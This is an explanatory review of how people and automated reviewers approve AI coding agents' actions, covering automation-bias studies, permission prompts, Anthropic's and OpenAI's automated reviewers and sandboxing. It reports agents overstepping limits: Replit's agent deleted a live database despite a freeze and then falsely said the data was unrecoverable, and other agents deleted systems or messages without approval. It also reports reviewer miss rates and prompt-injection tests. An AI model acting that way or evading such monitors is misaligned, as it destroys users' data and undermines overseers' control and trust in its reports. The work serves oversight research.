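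Whether an action is harmful can also depend on earlier steps that the user no longer sees. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a report, then asks to send that report to the auditor, and the recipient and file name look right.

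Hossain's team gave 80 volunteers six harmful and six harmless proposals each. Those who saw a short, ordinary approval prompt approved 55% of the harmful proposals and 92% of the harmless ones. Those who also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5% of the harmful proposals and slightly fewer of the harmless ones. Those who saw the same facts arranged around the consequence of the action approved 24.2% of the harmful proposals, but the difference from the full log could be due to chance.

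### When software objects to a prescription

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested 120 students in the last two years of medical degrees in Australia. Each student received a list of drugs to prescribe for each of nine invented patients. Every list contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient.

For three patients, the software gave no alerts. For another three, it correctly warned about the dangerous drug. For the remaining three, it missed the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one. The researchers told students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them against a drug reference, which they could open from the alert.

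Here the software proposes that the student not prescribe a drug. A commission error is withholding a safe drug because of a false alert, and an omission error is prescribing a dangerous drug because no alert appeared.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Lack of knowledge explains some of these errors, since students working without any software missed half of the dangerous drugs. But it cannot explain why they missed more when the software did not flag the danger. They could easily have found the right answer in the drug reference, so the increase looks like automation bias. The false alert may have added to it by leading students to think the software had finished checking the list.

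As in the flight experiment, the software could still help on balance. Suppose it flags a share *r* of dangerous drugs, and students miss dangers at the rates in the table:

share missed = 8.3% × *r* + 77.8% × (1 − *r*)

This falls below 49.1%, the share that students missed without alerts, once *r* exceeds about 41%. Students would therefore miss fewer dangerous drugs with software that caught only half of them than with no alerts. The calculation ignores the harm from false alerts and assumes that students would rely on such software to the same extent.

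Interruptions and longer lists of drugs made no clear difference to automation bias. These results can still fit Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which attention suffers when tasks compete, because students had to finish the interrupting task before they could continue, so the two did not compete at the same moment. Their half-finished orders also stayed on the screen, which Lyell and colleagues think made it easier to resume.

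### Practising clinicians

Lyell and colleagues cite an experiment by Goddard and colleagues in which general practitioners changed correct prescribing decisions to incorrect ones after receiving wrong advice. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a diagnostic system in which clinicians replaced their own correct decisions with the system's wrong ones in 6% of cases.

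Clinicians sometimes treat patients based on a computer's wrong reading. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

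Experience reduces the effect but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Because these figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, and not with unaided readings, the drops include both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

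Fluent, confident text from a language model could plausibly make the bias stronger than a bare alert or score does, but the review found no study that tested this directly.

### Why people approve some proposals and dismiss others

The opposite failure is alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many irrelevant warnings that they start overriding them unread, including the important ones. Lyell's students overrode correct alerts for about 8% of patients, often explaining that the patient needed treatment for the condition or regularly took the drug. That rate is a poor guide to override rates in a busy hospital, because the students saw few alerts and every correct one concerned a significant danger.

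The students prescribed the drug anyway after 36% of false alerts, more than four times as often as after correct ones. Many who overrode a false alert wrote that the drug reference showed no problem, so checking the reference did help those who tried it.

Frequent prompts may lead a developer to click "allow" and a doctor to click "override", probably because both choose the answer that lets them carry on. Approving a permission prompt lets the agent run a command it proposed, while dismissing a medication alert lets the doctor order a drug they had already chosen. The developer is agreeing with the software and the doctor is disagreeing with it, but the action goes ahead in both cases. An inline code suggestion doesn't block anything, so a developer can ignore it and keep typing, which fits the finding that developers leave most suggestions unaccepted.

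Past experience can strengthen a habit of approving suggestions or of overriding alerts. If 95 of 100 commands are sound and 95 of 100 medication alerts are irrelevant, a developer who always approves and a doctor who always overrides will each be right 95 times and let five harmful actions through.

The effort needed to override an alert also matters. Lyell's students could clear an alert by removing the drug, but had to give a reason to keep it. The patients were also invented, so withholding a needed drug hurt nobody. Both conditions may have encouraged students to obey false alerts, whereas a doctor with a real patient in pain has a strong reason to override them. For similar reasons, developers may approve an agent's commands without checking them and also dismiss a security scanner that repeatedly flags their own code.

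### What carries over to programming

Coding agents also show users plans, logs and summaries, so a reasonable-looking process can probably mislead developers as it misled Magentic-UI's users. For the clean-up script, an agent might report that it selected the inactive accounts, tried the script on a copy and is ready to delete them. A developer would have taken the same steps, but the report does not mention that the agent used the wrong date to select the accounts. Reviewers' attention may also narrow, because a list of changed lines directs them to what the agent changed and away from code that it should have changed but did not.

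The error rates from these experiments do not carry over to everyday coding, where errors are probably far less common than they were here or in Yan's study. Half of the proposals in Hossain's experiment were harmful, and half of the plans in He's were flawed.

Developers and doctors also have different ways to check a suggestion. A developer can run tests, compare versions and try a script on a copy of the data, but a doctor cannot try a drug without giving it to the patient. The doctor can use a drug reference to check whether two medicines are dangerous together. A developer has no similar reference for finding out that the shop meant the last login rather than the day the account was opened.

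The comparison with medicine is closest at the permission prompt, where a person approves an action with real consequences. But a pharmacist or nurse may catch a bad prescription before the patient takes the drug, while a command that a developer approves usually runs at once.

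## Which designs make people check before they accept?

In experiments, people have accepted fewer wrong proposals when they had to think before seeing the advice, and when a prompt showed an action's consequences. Both designs slowed people down, and people still accepted many of the wrong proposals. Other designs made people faster or more satisfied without clearly helping them catch errors.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

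Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt a quick decision and push people to think. They showed 199 people photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave advice, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to replace.

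The simple designs showed the advice and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs required people to decide before they saw the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

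The forcing designs cut false acceptance by a quarter. But when the AI was wrong, people who used these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. The benefit was less clear for the complete answer, which included the replacement. People followed wrong advice on it 26% of the time instead of 30%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Overall performance did not improve either. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the simple designs and 67% with the forcing designs. Forcing may have led people to reject some sound advice, but the difference could also be due to chance.

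If the same differences held for an assistant that is wrong only once in 20 proposals, forcing would produce about four fewer right answers per hundred. Forcing could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong proposal does far more harm than rejecting a sound one.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They also trusted the AI less (3.72 compared with 3.91) and were less keen to use the system often (3.62 compared with 3.78), but neither difference was statistically significant. Both were significant among people who scored high on "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy mental effort. These people may also benefit most from the designs, since their reliance on wrong advice fell from 77% to 57%. For the others it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be chance.

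Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision. A developer who had to wait 30 seconds at each of 100 permission prompts would spend 50 minutes waiting. Having people decide first makes more sense in code review, where Tufano and colleagues recommend that people look for faults before they see an AI's comments. This is harder with permission prompts, because the user usually has no command in mind until the agent proposes one.

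### Warnings and security instructions

A warning can point to a particular fault instead of slowing down every decision. *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) reports the experiment with a manipulated ChatGPT that Bappy and colleagues attribute to Serafini and colleagues. The researchers asked 76 freelance developers to write code for storing passwords. In three of the four conditions, an assistant resembling ChatGPT suggested the insecure method MD5. The researchers tested security prompts, warnings that the AI's suggestion was insecure, and published guidelines on password storage.

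All three made developers more aware of security. But 32% of those warned about the insecure suggestion still accepted weak code, mistakenly believing it was secure and often feeling confident about their choice. This figure alone doesn't show how much the warning helped, because that depends on how many developers would have accepted the code without it.

The researchers knew the suggestion was insecure because they had planted it. A real tool has to detect the fault first, and if it can identify MD5 reliably, it could suggest a safer method instead. Warnings are more useful when detection is uncertain, but then some will be false, which can lead to alert fatigue.

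A plain instruction can also help. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, let 21 students and 80 freelance developers use real AI tools for a similar task. Some were told, "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely." Among the freelancers, the instruction significantly improved the security of the code, and also telling them to use AI did not weaken the effect.

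The password instruction may have made the code more secure because developers could pass the requirement on to the assistant and get better suggestions, not because they examined the suggestions more closely. Many participants copied AI-generated code despite doubting its security. This may explain the apparent conflict with Skitka's flight study, where the word "Verify" on every directive only told people to check and made no difference.

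Some engineers in the study by Bappy and colleagues had devised security prompt templates, but neither tools nor employers supported the templates, so a developer in a hurry could easily skip them.

### Highlighting the code most likely to need changes

Highlighting is meant to direct a programmer's attention to the parts of a suggestion that need checking. A language model writes code one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the surrounding text. A tool can highlight the low-probability tokens, but these are often correct. For example, many names would work for a variable, so each has a low probability. The model can also give a high probability to common code that is wrong for the task.

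Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared marking tokens by their generation probability with marking the tokens that programmers were likely to edit. To find the likely edits, they asked nine programmers to correct completions from OpenAI's Codex model, with six programmers correcting each completion. The tool marked any token that at least four of the six had changed. They adjusted the probability method so that it marked about the same amount of text.

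In one task, the code was supposed to write a number in base 7 but added an extra zero to every result. The probability method marked correct words such as "if", "else" and "return", while the edit method marked only the faulty zero.

Thirty other programmers then did three tasks each, with a limit of ten minutes per task. They had a different display for each task:

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
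|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.28 minutes | 9.58 minutes | 8.61 minutes |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Average usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |
| Average share of tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

Programmers were significantly faster with the likely edits marked than with the improbable tokens marked. They were also about 40 seconds faster than with no highlights, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that marking likely edits led to faster work and better-targeted changes, but not that it helped people catch more faults. Similarly, the redesigned Magentic-UI display seemed to raise people's confidence but did not help them catch more errors.

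The edit method also relied on corrections that other programmers had already made to the same code, which an ordinary tool would not have. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a general tool could learn from usage data, but it would mostly learn to mark faults that developers notice and fix. If developers tend to overlook faulty date filters, the tool would be unlikely to highlight one.

Highlights could discourage people from looking further. In the base-7 task, deleting the marked zero made the code pass every test, but the code still failed in one case that the tests did not cover. A programmer who assumed the unhighlighted code was correct would make an omission error. Every completion in the study contained a fault, so the study could not measure how often highlights lead people to change correct code.

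### Placing checks within a task

When an agent carries out a long task, the timing of a check determines how much work an error can spoil. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents. The participants commonly looked at the result, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, and corrected it, after which the agent redid everything from that point. The researchers then built a model that places checks to minimise a task's expected duration.

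In simplified form, the time a check is expected to add is:

time to confirm + chance of an error × (time to find the error + time to redo the affected steps)

Suppose an agent takes 20 seconds for each of eight steps and makes a mistake in the first one. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo all eight steps, which takes 160 seconds. If the user also checks after the fourth step, the agent redoes only four, which takes 80 seconds. But if the mistake is in the last step, the earlier check takes time without saving any.

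Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The planned checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 seconds with a single check at the end to 228.9 seconds. Time fell by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late. Most participants (81%) preferred the planned checks.

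Slightly more (83%) agreed that the checks helped prevent harmful errors, but the reported results cover time and preference, not the share of errors that people caught. The model is based on the assumption that checking works, because it treats every step before an approved one as correct. In the earlier study with eight people, participants missed an error in five of 40 trials.

The model also measures only time, which suits a shopping cart, where the agent can redo a step, but not a command that deletes customer accounts or publishes private data. Zhou and colleagues suggest required checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is, but did not test this. Their comparison also has limited relevance to coding agents that ask about every command, because users of those agents already get many checks within a task.

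### Showing the consequence of several steps

Even a well-timed prompt can hide a problem if it shows only the next command. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a chart of monthly sales to the shop's public website, and tells it that customer details must stay private. The agent asks for permission to run three commands:

| Command in the prompt | Why it looks harmless |
|---|---|
| export_orders --output sales.csv | It saves order records on the developer's own computer |
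| cp sales.csv website/data/ | It copies a file from one local folder to another |
| publish website/ | It updates the website, as the developer asked |

The order records include customers' names and addresses, which anyone can download after the third command. The developer could approve each command for a sensible reason without noticing that together they publish private data.

Hossain and colleagues propose a prompt that shows the combined effect. For the third command, it might contain:

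- **Your instruction:** "Customer details must stay private."
- **Action:** Publish the folder "website" on the public site.
- **Combined effect:** The folder contains "sales.csv", which the agent created from the full order records. Publishing the folder would make customers' names and addresses public.

The developer now has to compare two statements instead of remembering what an earlier command put in the file. The system bases the description on a record of what the agent actually does, not on the agent's own account. When the agent creates a file, the system links it to every source the agent used. The user can check the description by opening the recorded steps behind it. The prompt leaves the user to decide whether the action breaks the instruction.

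Their experiment, in which half of the proposals were harmful, compared four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful proposals approved | Harmless proposals rejected | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
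| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Nearly three quarters of the fall in harmful approvals came from adding information. Arranging that information around the consequence lowered these approvals by another 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Somewhat better evidence suggests that the arrangement saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log.

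The drawbacks would matter more in everyday use, where harmful requests are probably much rarer. If ten out of 1,000 requests were harmful and people responded as they did in the experiment, they would approve about three fewer harmful requests with the consequence prompt than with the short description. They would also reject about 58 more harmless ones and spend almost five more hours deciding, based on the median decision times. That could be worthwhile for publishing data or deleting accounts, but hardly for listing the files in a folder.

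The consequence prompt may also be least helpful when the danger depends on links between several steps, as in the sales chart case. For the violations that Hossain and colleagues put in this category, people approved seven of 30 with the log and the same number with the consequence prompt. The researchers suggest a diagram of the steps or a step-by-step explanation instead, but have not tested either with users.

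The study assumed that the descriptions participants saw were correct. In a separate test without participants, the monitoring system flagged 107 of 120 violations (89%). If it misses one in real use, the prompt may describe a harmful action as if nothing were wrong. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong description could cause the automation bias they want to prevent, and they call for a study of whether people notice such mistakes.

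### What happens after many approvals

None of these experiments shows whether people would still check as carefully after weeks of use. Buçinca's participants answered 24 questions and Hossain's made 12 decisions, not counting practice. In Anthropic's test, testers who saw a dangerous command after answering many prompts were less likely to catch it than those who saw one early. A new display could similarly lose its effect once people are used to it.

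Letting users write rules in advance can limit the number of prompts, but in Yan's experiment it blocked less overreach than asking about every action. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) propose a coding agent that uses the user's decisions to learn when to ask. This resembles hiding code suggestions that a developer is unlikely to accept, except that when the agent doesn't ask, it goes ahead with the action.

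Hedwig uses 13 features, including the size of the change, its relevance to security, and the user's earlier approvals and denials, to estimate how much oversight an action needs. It then proceeds, proceeds and points out the action in a summary, or asks first. Five approvals of changes to one file make it less likely to ask about that file, while three denials make it more likely to ask. Users can also withdraw trust they have given and set limits that the learning cannot override.

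Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 software engineers before designing Hedwig but did not test it with users. They invented a cautious developer and a permissive one, gave Hedwig 20 made-up decisions for each, and had it carry out two small programming tasks with 11 file changes in total. A language model judged that the cautious developer would want to be asked about four of the changes. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, which received the same preferences in written instructions, asked about only two. For the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions, while Claude Code never asked.

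The test measures whether Hedwig asks at the right moments, but not whether a person would notice a fault when asked. It also treats the made-up approvals as what the developer really wants. Salerno and colleagues warn against this assumption, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference.

This could be a serious problem for Hedwig. Its test setup treated an approval rate of 90% or more as a preference for fewer questions, and Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts overall. Someone who has stopped reading the prompts could therefore teach Hedwig to ask less often, though they are the least likely to have judged the actions they approved. Hedwig also considers how carefully a developer reviews changes, which might reduce the problem, and fewer prompts might leave people more attention for the rest. To test this, researchers would have to let people use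 the agent long enough for it to adapt, then measure how many harmful actions it still asks about and how many of those the users reject.

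## Who or what should approve an agent's actions?

In Anthropic's test with paid testers, an automated reviewer stopped dangerous commands far more often than people who answered permission prompts did. But automated reviewers can mistakenly classify an action as authorised by the user. Isolating the agent limits the damage from an error even if nobody notices it, though a useful agent usually needs some access to the outside world. Companies often combine these arrangements because each one lets different errors through.

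| Arrangement | Errors it can prevent | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A human approves each action | Visible dangers, and actions that conflict with something only the user knows | Dangers the prompt doesn't show, and those a tired or hurried user approves |
| An automated reviewer approves | Destructive or out-of-bounds actions, even late in a long session | Actions it wrongly thinks the user authorised, and effects hidden in code it hasn't read |
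| The agent works in an isolated environment | Damage to anything outside that environment | Faulty work that someone later copies out, and harm through whatever access the agent keeps |
| A human approves only plans or high-stakes actions | A wrong approach, and dangers in the actions chosen for review | Mistakes in carrying out a sound plan, and dangerous actions that nobody classed as high-stakes |

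The faulty clean-up script could get through any of these safeguards. A person who approves each action may see only the script's name. An automated reviewer with the script's text and the user's request could detect the wrong date, but only if it correctly interprets the two date fields. In an isolated environment, the script deletes accounts from a copy of the database, so the shop loses nothing until someone runs it on the live one. A person who approves the plan reads "delete the accounts of inactive customers", which is what the shop wants.

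### How Anthropic's automated reviewer works

Most of Claude Code's actions in auto mode never reach the reviewer. Anthropic explains in its March 2026 post that reads, searches and edits inside the project folder run immediately. The user can inspect and reverse those edits through version control. The reviewer handles the rest, including shell commands and web requests. Auto mode also suspends allow-rules broad enough to run any code, such as one permitting all Python commands.

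The reviewer is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, and works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. Only the few actions it flags go to the slower second stage, where it receives the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier actions. The agent therefore can't use explanations to persuade the reviewer to approve a dangerous action, and a malicious instruction in a web page or file can't reach the reviewer directly through the results. The drawback is that the reviewer lacks context. If the agent asks to cancel a job the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that job in a search or made it up.

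When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

Anthropic tested the first stage alone and the two stages together:

| Test set | Error | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
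| 52 real overreaching actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the share of overreach that got through. The 17% miss rate is also imprecise, because it represents about nine misses out of 52 actions and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

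In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The user would know whether they had meant that, if they read and understood the approval request.

Later tests produced very different miss rates. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. But *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing that found a miss rate as high as 81%, with 36.8% of actions outside the reviewer's scope. This is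 probably the test that Yan says used deliberately ambiguous requests. Such requests are hard to review because the reviewer's judgement depends on what the user authorised.

### An example with 10,000 actions

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. If people catch 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, they stop about 3. A reviewer that catches 83%, as in the March test, stops about 17. At a false rejection rate of 0.4%, it also blocks about 40 of the 9,980 safe actions, so about seven in ten of its blocks are false alarms. The agent can usually recover from a false alarm by trying another approach.

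These rates come from different datasets. The 13.6% is for obviously dangerous commands planted in a coding study, the 83% for 52 real cases of overreach by Anthropic employees' agents, and the 0.4% for those employees' ordinary work. Other published rates change the result considerably:

| Who approves | Catch rate | Dangerous actions stopped, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| People, Anthropic's planted commands | 13.6% | 3 |
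| People, Yan's simulated assistant | 60% | 12 |
| Automated reviewer, outside testing at its worst | 19% | 4 |
| Automated reviewer, 52 real overreaching actions | 83% | 17 |
| Automated reviewer, Anthropic's planted commands | 89% | 18 |

The ranges for people and for the reviewer overlap. Only the planted commands allow a direct comparison, and the reviewer did much better on those. Ambiguous requests might be hard for people too, unless they made the request themselves. But nobody could approve 10,000 actions as attentively as Yan's participants approved 18, since even five seconds per action would add up to almost 14 hours.

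### Flagged sessions and the new default

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Serious harm meant a score of 7 or more, such as deleting rows from the live database that customers use, on a scale from 0 (a reversible change in the user's own workspace) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). Anthropic reports a gap at every severity level it tested.

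The way sessions are flagged could produce such a gap even if both modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, ten of which involve serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flag all ten. If they also flag 149 harmless manual sessions and 407 harmless auto mode sessions, serious harm appears in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Anthropic did not publish how many sessions were flagged in each mode, or what share of all sessions they made up.

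People may also save manual approval for riskier work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a company post about customers of auto mode, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. Broad allow-rules also remain active in manual sessions, while auto mode suspends them, so some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that no person saw. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but showing that it is would require random assignment.

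Anthropic used these results to justify changing the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended the new default to every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on those three plans. It still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

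### Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts its access to files and the network. By default, it can read files, edit them in a chosen folder and run local commands. It must request approval to go beyond those limits. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends these requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user. According to the product documentation, *Auto-review*, this changes only who approves the requests and leaves the sandbox's limits the same.

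In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), a team at OpenAI, illustrate the system with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use:

- 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without approval;
- the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720;
- it rejected seven, after which Codex found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

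Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, compared with three times here. Much of that reduction comes from the sandbox, which exempts 93% of the actions from review. As a result, the reviewer never sees a mistake made inside the sandbox, such as a faulty date filter in a project file.

OpenAI reports that its reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. It also caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, and 90.2% when the researchers included other attacks, such as destructive deletions. They consider most of the additional attacks it missed not serious enough to block. These figures do not show that OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's 17% miss rate is for real overreach.

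Trębacz and colleagues also report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests to leave the sandbox. Users had already approved the requests in this sample. If some of those users approved requests without reading them, agreeing with them would not always be correct.

Their own testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn that it does not guarantee security. They also do not expect the reviewer to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could make a request that looks harmless or act inside the sandbox.

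Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products, and the company tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. But without any reviewer, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the difference comes from the models. Auto-review still appears to have prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would have worked on Codex, and OpenAI released a newer version before Anthropic published the results.

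### Isolation and trial runs

An isolated environment limits the damage from a bad command even if nobody recognises it as bad. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes an optional sandbox for Claude Code that restricts shell commands' access to files and the network. A mistaken command in the sandbox can ruin the project folder but not the user's other documents. In its March post, Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

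Isolation also makes it possible to try a command before approving it. *Shall We Approve?*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the standard command, "make clean && make". In one project, this deletes only files that the next build will recreate, but in another, the project's instructions for "clean" also delete the source code and its history. A reviewer that reads only the command cannot tell which will happen.

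The Caper system first saves a snapshot of the environment, then runs the agent's command there with the network switched off. It records which files changed, whether the command read any passwords or keys, and whether it tried to connect to the internet. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

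Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in eight tasks with Caper and in at least 36 with each of six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked one of 102 matching tasks that had the same requests and commands but harmless tools. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and in at least 14.8% with the others.

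The researchers built the 102 tasks around the kind of hidden harm that Caper is meant to detect, so its advantage on them is unsurprising. They included Claude Code's auto mode in the comparison, but with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the result does not directly measure Anthropic's product.

A snapshot can restore only what is inside the environment, so it cannot bring back records on a remote server or recall an email. Caper disables the network for this reason. However, a command meant for the live customer database then produces only a failed connection, which shows the approver that the agent tried to reach the database but doesn't show which accounts it would have deleted.

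*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes letting agents take tentative actions that the system can roll back if a person later refuses permission. That would suit edits to files but not the publication of customers' addresses, because people could copy the addresses before anyone refused.

### Which actions should reach a person?

If people approve only high-stakes actions, someone or something has to decide which actions are high-stakes. Yan built a classifier that used tools' names and descriptions to sort them into categories, such as spending money or deleting something. In a simulation where the user prohibited one category at a time, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the prohibited tools and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the share of prohibited tools it missed to 11%, but led to unnecessary prompts for 7% of the other tools. Yan did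 not use this classifier in the experiment with participants, and warns that it is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

Some developers decide for themselves which actions need their approval. In Vorwerck's post, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but approves Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both rules depend on who an action affects, which is easier to recognise than whether a command contains a mistake. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional post, so they are not evidence of how most people use auto mode.

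Approving plans has different weaknesses. In He's experiment, most people trusted the flawed plans, and an agent may carry out even a sound plan incorrectly. Salerno and colleagues recommend that agents show more clearly which actions are reversible and let users reject one action without rejecting the whole approach.

Existing products often make such selective control difficult. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Users of the commercial agents often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that they could not easily inspect or adjust. Codex, for example, let users turn its reviewer on or off only for all tools in a session at once.

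Permission settings did not always work as labelled. Claude's chatbot once created an email draft without asking, although the permission was set to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail without asking. Michael and Roesner warn that commercial agents can appear to give users control while actually reducing it. Of the 21 proposed systems, only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Commercial products change quickly, so the details about them may be out of date.

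### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without his approval, but it ran the deletion commands anyway.

The agent did not ask for approval, so a careless approval was not the cause. Lemkin's rule existed only as an instruction to the model, and nothing in the software prevented the agent from breaking it. Yan mentions a similar case in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox.

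The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he restored it himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost recoverable data. He told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account.

Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, improving its tools for restoring data and working on a mode in which the agent can only plan. With the databases separated, a mistaken deletion during development should no longer reach the live data. Better restoration limits the loss if data is deleted anyway. Neither change depends on the agent obeying an instruction or on a person reading a prompt.

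### The AWS outage and Kiro

The second incident involved Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The Financial Times reported that changes made by Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025. According to The Decoder, the report said the agent had decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system.

Amazon rejected this account and blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access. It said the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. It argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action.

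A repost of the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them. Employees said that the engineer involved had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

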